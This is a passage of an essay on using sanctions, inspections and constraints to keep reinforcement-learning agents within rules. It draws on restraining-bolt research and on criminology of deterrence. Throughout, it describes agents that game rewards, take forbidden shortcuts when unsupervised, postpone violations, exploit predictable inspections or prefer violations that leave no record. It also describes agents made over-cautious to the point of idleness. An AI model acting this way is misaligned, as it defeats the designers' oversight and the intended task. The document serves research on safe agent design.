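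A designer could instead reward the agent for obeying. The restraining bolt, a technique named after a device in *Star Wars*, does this by giving a learning agent extra reward whenever its behavior satisfies a rule. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) showed in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that this can go wrong for rules that apply only in certain situations.

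An agent also satisfies such a rule when the situation it covers does not arise. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Neufeld and Ciabattoni give the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car with no pedestrians nearby complies at every step, so the reward for compliance acts as a negative step cost, and the car can gain by prolonging the trip.

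Neufeld and colleagues gave an example in which no size of reward produces the intended behavior. A merchant crosses a small map, earning 50 for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells at the market. It can get ore from a rock and wood from a tree, but a rule forbids cutting the tree. The merchant starts in an area with bandits. It can fight its way out or keep trying to escape, which always fails and brings a penalty of 50 after fifteen tries. The discount factor is 0.9.

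The table gives the merchant's return for three courses of action, first with a reward of *r* for every compliant step and then with a sanction of *r* for cutting the tree.

| Course of action | Return with compliance rewards | Return with a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Sell only the ore | 75.4 + 6.51*r* | 75.4 |
| Sell the ore and the forbidden wood | 143.0 + 5.86*r* | 143.0 − 0.66*r* |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 + 7.94*r* | −10.3 |

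With compliance rewards, *r* must be above 103.14 for the merchant to leave the tree alone. But it must also be below 59.99, or the merchant will do better by staying with the bandits and collecting rewards for not cutting a tree it never reaches. With a sanction, the lower limit is still 103.14, but there is no upper limit, because staying with the bandits earns nothing extra however large *r* is.

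For this reason, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the rewards with sanctions and called the method a Normative Restraining Bolt. The designer describes each violation in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the merchant left home and had not reached the market by sunset". A program turns the description into an automaton, which tracks the relevant history and triggers the sanction when the violation is complete. The agent observes both its surroundings and the automaton's state, so it can learn, for example, that it still has a deadline to meet.

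### Calculating the sanction

In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues still set the sanctions by trial and error. A designer can avoid guesswork by working out the largest possible gain from a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) does this for an agent that must keep out of unsafe states. Suppose that the reward per step always lies between *r*min and *r*max, that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within *H* steps, and that an agent in an unsafe state stays there and loses *C* on every step from then on. At best, the unsafe action brings *H* steps at *r*max before the losses begin. At worst, an agent that stays safe gets *r*min forever. Safe actions are therefore always better if

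*C* > (*r*max − *r*min)/*γ*ᴴ − *r*max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, *C* must exceed about 1.9 if the unsafe state is ten steps away and about 7.2 if it is twenty steps away. The formula requires little knowledge of the environment, but because it assumes the worst case, it may give a much larger penalty than necessary. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent instead updates an estimate of the required penalty as it learns and applies the latest estimate whenever it reaches an unsafe state.

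Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, calculate the smallest sanctions that will work for a particular environment and set of rules. The designer supplies a ranking of the rules instead of the sanctions. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Treat each rule as a separate objective, with a score of −1 for every violation. Each policy now has a list of scores, one per rule, plus its reward for the task itself.
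2. Find every policy that would be the best choice under some combination of sanctions. This set is called the convex hull, and a policy outside it can be ignored, since no sanctions would make it the agent's best choice.
3. From this set, select the policy that breaks the top-ranked rule least. If several tie, select the one among them that breaks the second rule least, and continue down the ranking.
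4. Find the sanctions with the smallest total that still give the selected policy a higher return than every other policy in the set. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

The agent then learns by ordinary trial and error with those sanctions in its reward function.

Absent Supervisor with a permanent supervisor shows what the last step does. There are two policies to compare. The permitted route has no violations and returns 41, while the shortcut has one violation and returns 47 before the sanction. With a small safety margin *ε*, the only requirement is

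41 ≥ 47 − *F* + *ε*

The smallest sanction is therefore just over *ck*, which is 6. In larger tasks, the linear program makes the same comparison for every policy in the set, so it also accounts for routes that break several rules or break one rule several times.

### What the calculation guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes reward under the calculated sanctions breaks the highest-ranked rule as little as possible, then the second as little as possible given the first, and so on. If the rules never conflict, the policy minimizes violations of all of them at once.

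The guarantee covers a discounted count of violations, in which later ones count for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, two violations after ten steps count as about 0.7 in total, less than the 1 for an immediate violation. An agent could therefore satisfy the guarantee by delaying violations instead of avoiding them.

The proof also assumes that the agent learns the best policy, which trial and error may not find, and that the automaton detects every violation (*p* = 1). If every violation had the same chance *p* of being detected, a designer could divide the calculated sanctions by *p*, as in Becker's argument, but if some violations were easier to hide than others, the designer would have to know the probability for each.

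The calculation can also take a lot of time and memory, because the number of policies in the set can grow exponentially with the number of situations the agent can encounter. For two rules on a small map, finding the sanctions took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. However, if the designer later suspends a rule, they may need to repeat only the last step.

### Breaking a lesser rule to meet a deadline

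That map, though still small, was a larger version of the merchant's world. The top-ranked rule required the merchant to reach the market before sunset, and the second required it to stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area, so the merchant could not obey both rules.

When only the rule about danger applied, the merchant circled near home until the episode ended. When both rules applied, it went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second and reached the market before sunset. Going through the second area would have let it gather more resources.

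The calculated sanctions were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important rule had the larger sanction. This is probably because the merchant already wanted to reach the market to sell its goods. Those earnings offset most of the sanction for entering the first area, and the lateness sanction only had to cover the rest. But the danger sanction had to outweigh the extra resources beyond the second area. The size of a sanction therefore reflects how tempting the violation is, and designers who assign the largest sanctions to the most important rules may get the wrong behavior.

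The run also shows that a deadline does not have to lead to unlimited rule-breaking, since the merchant committed only the one violation it needed to arrive on time. But this depended on the designer, who had already ranked punctuality above avoiding danger. With the opposite ranking, the merchant would presumably have stayed at home.

### Searching for sanctions in larger environments

The full calculation is impractical for most realistic tasks. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replace it with a search, tested on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. For each set of rules, the researchers trained agents with 100 different combinations of sanctions between 50 and 5,000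 and kept the combination that produced the best behavior.

They also relaxed the ranking. Under a strict ranking with collisions at the top, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk of one. In the new version, the researchers weight each rank ten times as heavily as the one below it when they score an agent's behavior, so a large improvement on a lesser rule can justify slightly worse performance on a more important one.

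One rule forbade eating ghosts. Without sanctions, agents using a learning algorithm called DQN ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With a sanction of 1,637, the value the search selected, they ate about one every 110 games, and their win rate rose from 84% to 93%. Their average score fell from 1,490 to 869, but the ghosts they no longer ate would have been worth about 740 points, which more than accounts for the drop.

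The search lacks the calculation's guarantee and is not designed to find the smallest sanctions. When Neufeld and colleagues applied it to the merchant, they got different sanctions but the same behavior. The search is also slow. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, and each combination required five agents, so a full search at that length would take about 2,500 core-hours.

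### How far guesses can miss

Trial and error would be good enough if designers' guesses were usually close, as they were for the merchant. In 2024 the researchers chose sanctions of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over goods when attacked there. The later calculation gave minimums of 2.9 and 67.7, so both guesses were about 75% larger than necessary.

Reward functions for self-driving cars have been much further off, as Knox and colleagues found with their parked-car comparison. To see how far off, take a simplified reward function that gives *G* for a completed trip, −*F* for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. If *s* is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

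*sG* = (1 − *s*)*F*

The car then completes *F*/*G* trips for every crash. Each crash adds half a trip of driving, so the distance per crash is *F*/*G* + 0.5 trip lengths. If the crash penalty is ten times the reward for a 10-kilometer trip, the reward function favors driving even if the car crashes every 105 kilometers.

Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this driver would still be acceptable under even the strictest of their nine reward functions. In the simplified formula, lowering the acceptable crash rate to this driver's would require a crash penalty at least 2,000 times as large relative to the value of the trip.

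The mistake is easy to miss because a penalty can look large next to the other numbers in a reward function and still be tiny compared with the risk it is meant to prevent.

### Marginal deterrence

If all violations carry the same enormous sanction, an agent that is going to break a rule anyway has no reason to choose a minor violation over a serious one. The economist George Stigler raised this problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), an essay from 1970. If a thief would lose a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Stigler called the missing incentive marginal deterrence.

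Suppose a minor violation saves an agent four steps and a serious one saves six, with a step cost of 1. Both carry a sanction of 30 and a 10% chance of detection, so the expected sanction for each is 3. The agent then gains 1 from the minor violation and 3 from the serious one, so it commits the serious one. Raising the sanction for the serious violation above 50 would lead the agent to prefer the minor one. Raising both sanctions above 60 would deter both.

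This suggests a partial defense of large sanctions, since it doesn't matter that they are all the same size if they deter every violation. Their equal size becomes a problem when some violation will happen regardless, for example because an agent cannot otherwise meet a deadline that outranks the rule. The merchant was in this situation because it could not avoid the first dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues note that if the sanction had applied only once, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second. Their automaton therefore resets after each violation, so that the next one is also sanctioned.

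Stigler proposed making expected punishment rise with the gain from the offense. A designer can do this with separate sanctions for what the agent does after a first violation. The merchant was penalized 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and another 67.7 for refusing to hand over its goods there, so after entering, it still had a strong reason to limit the damage by handing them over.

Graduated sanctions are hard to reconcile with the extreme version of Becker's argument, because if every offense already carries the maximum fine, serious offenses can't be punished more. Smaller violations need smaller sanctions, so deterring them requires detecting them more often. Stigler also expected the authorities to pursue serious offenders more persistently, which would raise the probability of punishment along with its size.

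The linear program does not fully solve the problem either. It ensures that the selected policy beats every alternative, but it does not rank the alternatives by harm, so an agent that fails to learn the selected policy could settle on a very harmful one.

### Over-caution

A large sanction can also make an agent abandon its task. In arguing that high fines are harmless, Polinsky and Shavell assume that people can avoid them by complying. People cannot always do so if the authorities make mistakes. The same applies to automated sanctions. Neufeld and colleagues warn that if a program wrongly labels permitted behavior as a violation, the resulting punishments can slow training and lead to worse policies.

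Let *q* be the probability that an agent receives the sanction even though it complied. The shortcut then pays when

*ck* > (*p* − *q*)*F*

As Stigler observed, convicting innocent people weakens deterrence because it narrows the difference in expected outcomes between obeying and offending. It also lowers the expected reward of taking the permitted route, and larger sanctions lower it further.

Suppose that in Absent Supervisor the agent could decline the task for a return of 0, and that the supervisor mistakenly sanctioned it on 5% of trips along the permitted route. A sanction above 820 would then make complying worse than declining. If the supervisor detected 10% of real violations, any sanction above 120 would deter the shortcut, so sanctions between 120 and 820 would work. If detection fell to 5.5%, no sanction would make the permitted route the agent's best choice, because deterring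 the shortcut would take a sanction above 1,200, and the agent would then do better to decline the task.

Becker's savings therefore depend on how the designer reduces detection. Halving the number of inspections halves both *p* and *q*, so doubling the sanction restores the original incentives. A cheaper but less accurate inspection may lower *p* but not *q*, in which case a larger sanction also raises the expected penalty for compliant agents.

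Even when applied without mistakes, a large sanction can make an agent learn to do nothing, because the agent breaks rules by accident early in training. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an older set of experiments from Weights & Biases, illustrates this in a grid game where agents had to remove some patterns of cells without disturbing others. Small penalties for disturbances made little difference. Disturbances fell to almost zero only above a penalty of about 0.35, where the agents' performance also dropped quickly. No intermediate penalty produced an agent that was both safe and useful. In a harder version, where agents had to create patterns, every agent scored worse overall than one that did nothing.

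Knox and colleagues consider the same objection for self-driving cars, where a heavy crash penalty could teach a policy that still drives badly never to move. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the car improves. The final reward function would then be as strict as the designer wants, without teaching the car early in training to stay still.

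The Pac-Man results suggest that large sanctions don't always make agents too cautious, since agents that faced a large sanction for eating ghosts from the beginning won more games than before. But these agents had a simple rule to follow and many other ways to score. When the researchers added a conflicting rule that required eating a ghost early in the game, the outcome depended on the learning algorithm. Agents using PPO, the algorithm for which the researchers had selected the sanctions, won 82% of their games, while agents using DQN won only 18% with the same sanctions. A sanction that is large enough in theory may therefore still need testing with the agent that will face it.

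## The view that detection should be made more certain

In the condition for a worthwhile shortcut, *ck* > *pF*, certainty and severity are interchangeable. Horst Entorf's *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (2012) describes a driver who can pay €3 for a parking space or park without paying and risk a €20 fine. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is €2, so a risk-neutral driver parks without paying. The city could deter this driver by raising the fine above €30 or by catching more than 15% of offenders. Becker's argument favors the higher fine because it costs less. The rival view is that offenders respond more strongly to the chance of being caught than to the size of the fine, so the city should focus on catching more of them.

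### From Beccaria to Nagin

The Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that punishments curb crime through their certainty rather than their cruelty, and that even a moderate punishment makes a strong impression if it is sure to follow. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that modern research generally supports Beccaria, with a refinement.

Offenders are punished only if the police catch them, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts them and a judge imposes a sentence. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of all these stages, and almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first, getting caught. Nagin therefore concludes more narrowly that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences. The evidence does not show that making prison automatic after an arrest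 deters anyone. NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, summarizes Nagin's earlier work in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) and likewise reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely.

If the police catch 10% of offenders and the courts punish half of those, *p* is 5%. Doubling either the share caught or the share punished would raise *p* to 10%. An agent that cares only about expected reward would respond the same way to either change, but for people, Nagin's refinement supports only doubling the share caught.

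Being caught must still carry a penalty. In a randomized trial that Nagin describes, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells" and, as Nagin points out, not the miracle of certainty.

The most convincing evidence on how the risk of being caught affects crime comes from sudden changes in policing that were not caused by changes in crime. In September 1944, German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. In Washington, police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half during terrorism alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime fell. In a randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations,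 and calls reporting crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places.

Nagin thinks police deter mainly as sentinels, whose presence makes an offense look too risky to attempt, and finds little evidence that faster responses or better investigations deter. This is less encouraging for designers of artificial agents, because a visible sentinel gives an agent a reason to comply only while the sentinel is there, as with the visible supervisor in the gridworld.

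Economists summarize such effects as elasticities. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 10% increase in policing reduces crime by about 5%. Chalfin and McCrary obtained roughly that figure for American cities between 1960 and 2010, weighting each crime by its cost to society. Entorf reports median elasticities of about −0.7 for the certainty of punishment and −0.4 for its severity, from a survey of 20 older studies. By these figures, severity also deters crime, but less than certainty does. The size of the gap is uncertain because studies of that generation often could not separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on how much punishment the authorities imposed.

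In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of more recent economic research, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. The finding about work parallels Jarne Ornia and colleagues' point that a better-rewarded alternative can succeed where a larger penalty fails.

### Speeding, where the gain is time

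Speeding closely resembles the shortcuts that artificial agents take, because the driver mostly gains time. It also fits deterrence theory unusually well. In a meta-analysis of 700 studies that Entorf describes, speeding was among the offenses that fell most consistently when enforcement increased.

Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied automatic cameras in Říčany, a town just outside Prague. The cameras measured the average speed of every passing car over several hundred meters. The data cover 26 million trips by more than 1.3 million cars over four years. A car received a ticket if its measured speed was at least 14 km/h over the limit, a threshold the police never announced. At 23 km/h over, the fine rose from about $40 to $85.

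These thresholds create natural experiments. A car recorded just above 14 km/h over the limit differs little from one recorded just below, except that its owner receives a ticket. Dušek and Traxler compared how such cars were driven over the following months. Among ticketed cars, the share of trips above the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70%. The effect had not faded two years later.

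Fines did not rise for repeat offenders, insurers did not learn of the tickets, and nobody lost their license, so a ticket did not change the penalty for the next offense. A perfectly informed driver would therefore not have reacted to one, and the drivers who did react must have revised their beliefs about enforcement. This makes the study evidence about perceived certainty, since the real chance of a ticket above the hidden threshold was close to 100% throughout.

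After one ticket, drivers mostly slowed to just below the legal limit, although they could have avoided every further ticket and kept most of the time saved by exceeding it by just under 14 km/h. They apparently concluded that any speeding was risky, so they never discovered how much the police tolerated. Dušek and Traxler conclude that keeping the threshold secret made each ticket more effective.

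A $40 fine reduced speeding by a third. Raising it by $45 had no statistically significant additional effect on average, and mattered only in driving conditions that favored speeding. The two effects are not quite comparable, because the initial $40 fine also showed drivers that the cameras worked.

In *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, Kaila (2026) tested the effect of larger fines by linking speed camera tickets in Finland to tax records. Drivers up to 20 km/h over the limit pay a fixed fine of €140 to €200. Above that, the fine depends on income and has no maximum, and an ice hockey player had to pay about €120,000 in 2019. If drivers took these amounts into account, many would drive just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. Kaila found no bunching, even among high earners.

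But drivers did react to large fines once they received them. Drivers just above the threshold paid about €200 more on average than those just below and were 15% less likely to commit another traffic offense in the next six months. The effect was close to zero for the poorest quarter of drivers, whose fines rose by about €50, and largest for the richest quarter, whose fines rose by about €500. After twelve months, the average effect was no longer statistically significant.

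Kaila uses this reaction to distinguish between two possible reasons for the missing bunching. Drivers might not know about the jump, or they might know about it but find it too much trouble to adjust their speed so precisely. In the second case, they would have knowingly risked a large fine and would learn nothing from getting one. Drivers did change their behavior, so at least some of them must not have known how the fines worked. Kaila suggests that they assume fines rise steadily with speed, then correct this assumption after getting an unexpectedly large fine.

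Other studies that Kaila cites offer more evidence that severe fines deter speeding. German drivers bunch below the speeds at which fines rise, perhaps because the German fine schedule is stable and the same for everyone. An American study found that harsher fines reduced later speeding. Severe fines seem able to deter drivers who know what they would pay.

### Swift and delayed tickets

Beccaria also held that punishment is more useful the sooner it follows the crime, because people then connect the two more strongly. In a survey of crime researchers reported in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), 48% said that swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, although most also said that evidence was scarce or that they knew of none.

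When the speed camera system in Říčany started, missing approvals and a backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers arranged for the town's software to process about 11,250 tickets in random order, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers' likelihood of speeding fell by 34% to 44% after a ticket, with no reliable difference between swift and delayed tickets.

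Drivers were 7% to 9% less likely to pay on time when their tickets were sent one to three months late, possibly because a slow authority seemed less likely to pursue late payers. A prompt ticket also gets the driver to slow down sooner.

Supporters of swift punishment often cite a Hawaiian program that promised probationers certain and immediate penalties for violations such as failing a drug test. Its early results were encouraging, but Dušek and Traxler note that later trials elsewhere failed to reproduce them. The program also changed the severity, certainty and swiftness of punishment at the same time.

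The results for drivers may not carry over to artificial agents. A few weeks' delay hardly changes how much a $40 fine matters to a person, but an agent that discounts heavily gives a late sanction little weight. A learning agent also has to work out which of its actions caused the sanction, which is harder when more actions come in between.

### Behavior away from the cameras

In Bogotá, detection is certain in a few places and nearly absent elsewhere. The city marks its speed cameras with signs and brightly painted poles, and navigation apps show where they are. In *Behavioral responses to fines*, Ferro (2026) studied about 157,000 vehicles that exceeded the posted limit at a camera in late 2024. As in Říčany, the city issued most tickets only to vehicles above a secret, higher limit, so Ferro could compare vehicles just above that limit with those just below it.

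Vehicles that received a ticket were less likely to speed past cameras in the following six months, but they were no less likely to be in a crash. Ferro uses crashes as an indirect measure of speeding where there are no cameras. This evidence is not conclusive, because crashes are rare and have many causes. In Říčany, Dušek and Traxler found no sign that drivers compensated for slowing down near cameras by speeding elsewhere.

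Ferro also divided the vehicles by market price, as a rough guide to the owner's wealth. The fine was the same for everyone, half the monthly minimum wage. After a ticket, owners of more expensive vehicles sped less at cameras and had fewer crashes, while owners of cheaper vehicles did not slow down and had more crashes. A simple theory of severity predicts the reverse, since the fine cost owners of cheaper vehicles a larger share of their wealth. Ferro argues that these drivers considered the fine unfair and refused to change their behavior where the state could not force them to. The data contain no direct measure of what drivers thought was fair, and only 67,000 of the vehicles had a known or estimated price.

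### Why detection might matter more than the penalty

NIJ attributes the weak deterrent effect of harsher laws partly to people not knowing the penalties. *Learning by offending* examines a French reform that drastically increased sentences for one type of repeat offense. Media coverage had no apparent effect in the short run. People with first-hand experience of the new law later committed fewer of the targeted crimes, as did their codefendants, but defendants who were in the same courtroom for a different case did not.

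An artificial agent could share this ignorance at the start of training, when it has never received the sanction. Once it has, the size of the sanction is a number in its reward, with no complicated schedule to misunderstand. If the agent no longer learns from rewards after training, its only information about a sanction or an inspection comes from that training and from its instructions, which might include a notice that an auditor will review its work.

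Another explanation is that being caught has costs of its own. Nagin points out that an arrest can damage a person's reputation, relationships and job prospects whatever the sentence, and that these informal costs may far exceed the formal ones. If *S* is the informal cost, the offense pays when

*ck* > *p*(*F* + *S*)

Doubling the certainty of detection, *p*, doubles the whole expected cost of offending, but doubling the formal sanction, *F*, increases only part of it. With a sanction of 30 and an informal cost of 70, the expected cost rises by 100% in the first case and 30% in the second. If this were the only difference between certainty and severity, Entorf's median elasticities would imply an informal cost about three-quarters as large as the formal sanction.

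This explanation does not apply to an agent that only maximizes reward, since it has no reputation to protect. A designer could make detection itself reduce the agent's reward, for example by ending the task as soon as an inspector finds a violation. But the lost reward would be part of *F*, and raising the sanction would have the same effect.

A third possibility is that people learn mainly from their own experience, and rare punishments give them little to learn from. *Exposure to Law Enforcement and Deterrence* (Traxler, 2025) reviews evidence from tax evasion, traffic violations and financial crimes that personal experience of enforcement shapes beliefs about risk and deters later offenses. Of the three explanations, this one applies best to reinforcement learning agents, because they learn about sanctions by trial and error.

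Suppose that the agent in Absent Supervisor cannot see the supervisor and gains six points by taking the shortcut. A sanction of 20 points with a 50% chance of detection and a sanction of 1,000 points with a 1% chance both subtract 10 points on average, so either should deter it. But until the agent receives a sanction, everything it has experienced favors the shortcut. If it tries the shortcut twenty times, it has an 82% chance of never receiving the 1,000-point sanction, compared with about one chance in a million of never receiving the 20-point sanction.

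However, artificial agents probably learn more precisely than the drivers in Říčany. Dušek and Traxler's model assumes that drivers do not speed just to find out what happens, because experimenting isn't worth it. Reinforcement learning algorithms experiment by design, often over millions of steps. An agent trained on the Říčany roads would probably discover that 13 km/h over the limit never brings a ticket and settle there, so a secret threshold would lose much of its value. Some people seem to learn this way too, since drivers who received a second ticket had slowed only modestly after the first.

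### How strong is the case against severity?

Certainty may look better partly because severity is harder to study. Governments often change the number of police on a street, but they rarely change prison sentences, and when they do, they tend to make long sentences longer. Researchers also have to separate deterrence from the crime that prison prevents by locking people up.

Nagin singles out a few studies that largely overcome these problems. In Florida, offending did not fall detectably at age 18, when young people begin to face adult courts. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In California, people who risked at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offense had about 20% fewer arrests than a comparable group, although the cost of the extra imprisonment probably exceeded the benefit. A review published by the funder Coefficient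 Giving reproduced studies of incarceration and found that most showed little deterrence from harsher sentences.

Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns: short sentences can deter, but lengthening already long ones does very little. This is narrower than the claim that severity doesn't matter. It also has little bearing on whether a designer should make a sanction worth 30 steps or 60, because an extra decade in prison lies far in an offender's future, while an extra 30 points can be deducted immediately.

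Laboratory experiments avoid many of the measurement problems because researchers can set the probability and severity of punishment exactly. In a 2012 experiment, the economist Lana Friesen found that increasing the severity of punishment deterred participants more than an equivalent increase in its probability. Becker's theory allows for this result, since which increase deters more depends on people's attitudes to risk. Laboratory participants who know the odds and the fine also don't have the ignorance that Kaila found among Finnish drivers. An agent that has learned its environment thoroughly may resemble the participants more than the drivers in this respect.

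The certainty and severity of punishment are not always separable, even in a laboratory. In *Does the Severity of Sanctions Influence Learning about Enforcement Policy?*, Friehe, Langenbach and Mungan (2023) had people play a game in which they could take money from others without knowing whether their chance of being caught was high or low. The severity of the sanction affected how those who were caught revised their estimate of that chance. A harsher fine may therefore change perceived certainty as well as the penalty for being caught.

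### Paying for detection with random inspections

The remaining objection is that detection is expensive, which was Becker's original reason for preferring high fines. For crime, the usual answer is that severe punishment is expensive too. Durlauf and Nagin tentatively conclude that governments could reduce crime without spending more by shortening prison sentences and using the savings for policing. A designer of artificial agents has no such savings, because large sanctions cost nothing to impose.

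Authorities can sometimes spend less on enforcement if people overestimate the risk of being caught. In the model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naïve Offenders* (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2020), some offenders hold a fixed belief about the level of enforcement unless the authority reveals the actual level. If there are enough of these offenders, the best policy is to enforce the law lightly and let them keep overestimating enforcement. A learning agent that keeps trying the shortcut would eventually correct this overestimate.

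A more dependable way to save money is to inspect at random and without warning. If an inspector checks every fifth task, an agent that works out the pattern can break the rule in the other four. If the inspector instead picks the same number of tasks at random, the agent has to account for a 20% chance of inspection on every task.

Let *r* be the share of tasks inspected and *d* the probability that an inspection exposes a violation. Certainty is then *rd*, and inspections deter the shortcut when

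*r* > *ck*/(*dF*)

The break-even certainty of detection in Absent Supervisor is 20%, so if only half of the inspections found the violation, the inspector would have to check more than 40% of episodes.

The inspector can save more by checking most often where the shortcut saves the most time. The table below assumes 1,000 tasks of two kinds, with a step cost of 1, a sanction of 30 and inspections that always find a violation.

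| Type of task | Number | Steps saved | Break-even inspection rate | Inspections at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | 800 | 3 | 10% | 80 |
| Long detour | 200 | 12 | 40% | 80 |

Slightly more than 160 inspections are enough to deter the shortcut if the inspector uses a different rate for each kind of task. A single rate for all tasks would have to exceed 40%, which means more than 400 inspections. Spreading 200 inspections evenly would deter the shortcut on the short detours but not on the long ones, where the incentive to take it is greatest. The inspector can make the rates public, as long as the agent cannot predict which individual tasks will be inspected.

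Keeping inspections unpredictable takes some care. Dušek and Traxler cite a study of crackdowns on drunk driving in India, in which drivers quickly learned where the police were checking and for how long, and adjusted. An inspector of software agents can avoid giving such clues by examining a record of the work after it is finished, much as the Říčany cameras recorded every car without a flash. But the record has to contain evidence of the violation. If an agent can choose between a shortcut that shows up in the record and one that does not, frequent inspections will push it toward the hidden one, which no inspection rate can deter because *d* is zero.

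## The view that rules should be constraints and not prices

A sanction of any finite size stops deterring violations once time is valuable enough. In Absent Supervisor, a sanction of 30 fails when the step cost exceeds 5, even if the agent is certain to be punished, and a sanction of 3,000 would fail above 500. Larger sanctions and better detection raise this threshold but cannot remove it. Supporters of constraints argue that some rules should have no such threshold. They think the designer should state how many violations are acceptable, often none, and have the agent find the best policy within that limit.

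### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*. According to a 1985 summary in the journal *Regulation*, a price is what people pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Prices usually rise smoothly, so a little more of a good costs a little more money. A sanction starts with a jump, because even a slight violation brings the full penalty.

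A typical sanction is more than enough to deter most people, so moderate changes in its size or frequency have little effect, whereas moving the line between permitted and forbidden behavior changes what many people do. With a price, people constantly weigh costs against benefits, so even a small change in the price affects behavior. Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know which behavior they want but cannot easily measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best.

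By this account, the same punishment can work as a sanction or as a price. At a step cost of 1, a guaranteed punishment of 30 is five times what the shortcut gains, and a punishment of 25 or 40 would produce the same behavior. At a step cost of 5, the shortcut also gains 30, so the slightest change in either number determines whether the agent takes it. The rule is the same in both cases, but an agent that only maximizes reward has no concept of a forbidden action beyond the size of the punishment.

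### The day-care experiment

People can also come to see a sanction as a price. The best-known evidence comes from private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents came after closing time. The parents' contract mentioned no consequence for lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pickups at ten centers for 20 weeks. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. At the start of week 17, they removed it without explanation.

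The table shows the average number of late pickups per center per week.

| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations for the increase in lateness. One is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. Before, they may have worried that repeated lateness would have serious consequences, such as the center expelling their child. After the fine was introduced, they could conclude that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. The other explanation is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of the teacher's generosity, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the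 fine ended. Weak detection cannot explain the increase, because the centers routinely wrote down who was late. The condition *ck* > *pF* cannot explain it either, since adding a penalty should never make an offense more attractive if nothing else changes.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports the same pattern in another ten centers. This time the data covered individual families, and lateness increased most among those who had been late most often before the fine.

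Fines do not always have this effect. In later survey experiments about the same situation, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that monthly late pickups fell from about 159 to 96 after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced fines at its 32 children's centers. Those fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff, so it is unclear which of these features caused the drop.

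Gneezy and Rustichini's result shows that a small sanction can weaken other reasons to comply. It is not evidence against large sanctions, and they accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. An agent that only maximizes reward has no sense of obligation to lose, but learning the size of a sanction could also make it stop complying. Suppose that it would gain 36 from a shortcut and thinks the sanction is equally likely to be 30 or 100. The expected sanction is 65, so it complies. If it then learns that the sanction is 30, it takes the shortcut.

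### Setting a limit and letting the sanction adjust

The standard way to give a learning agent a constraint is a constrained Markov decision process. This is a model of a task in which each action produces a reward and, separately, a cost that records violations. The agent's goal is to

maximize expected reward, subject to expected violations ≤ *d*

where *d* is the limit. Definitions differ on how to count. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) discounts later violations, which leaves the agent a reason to postpone them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) counts every violation in full.

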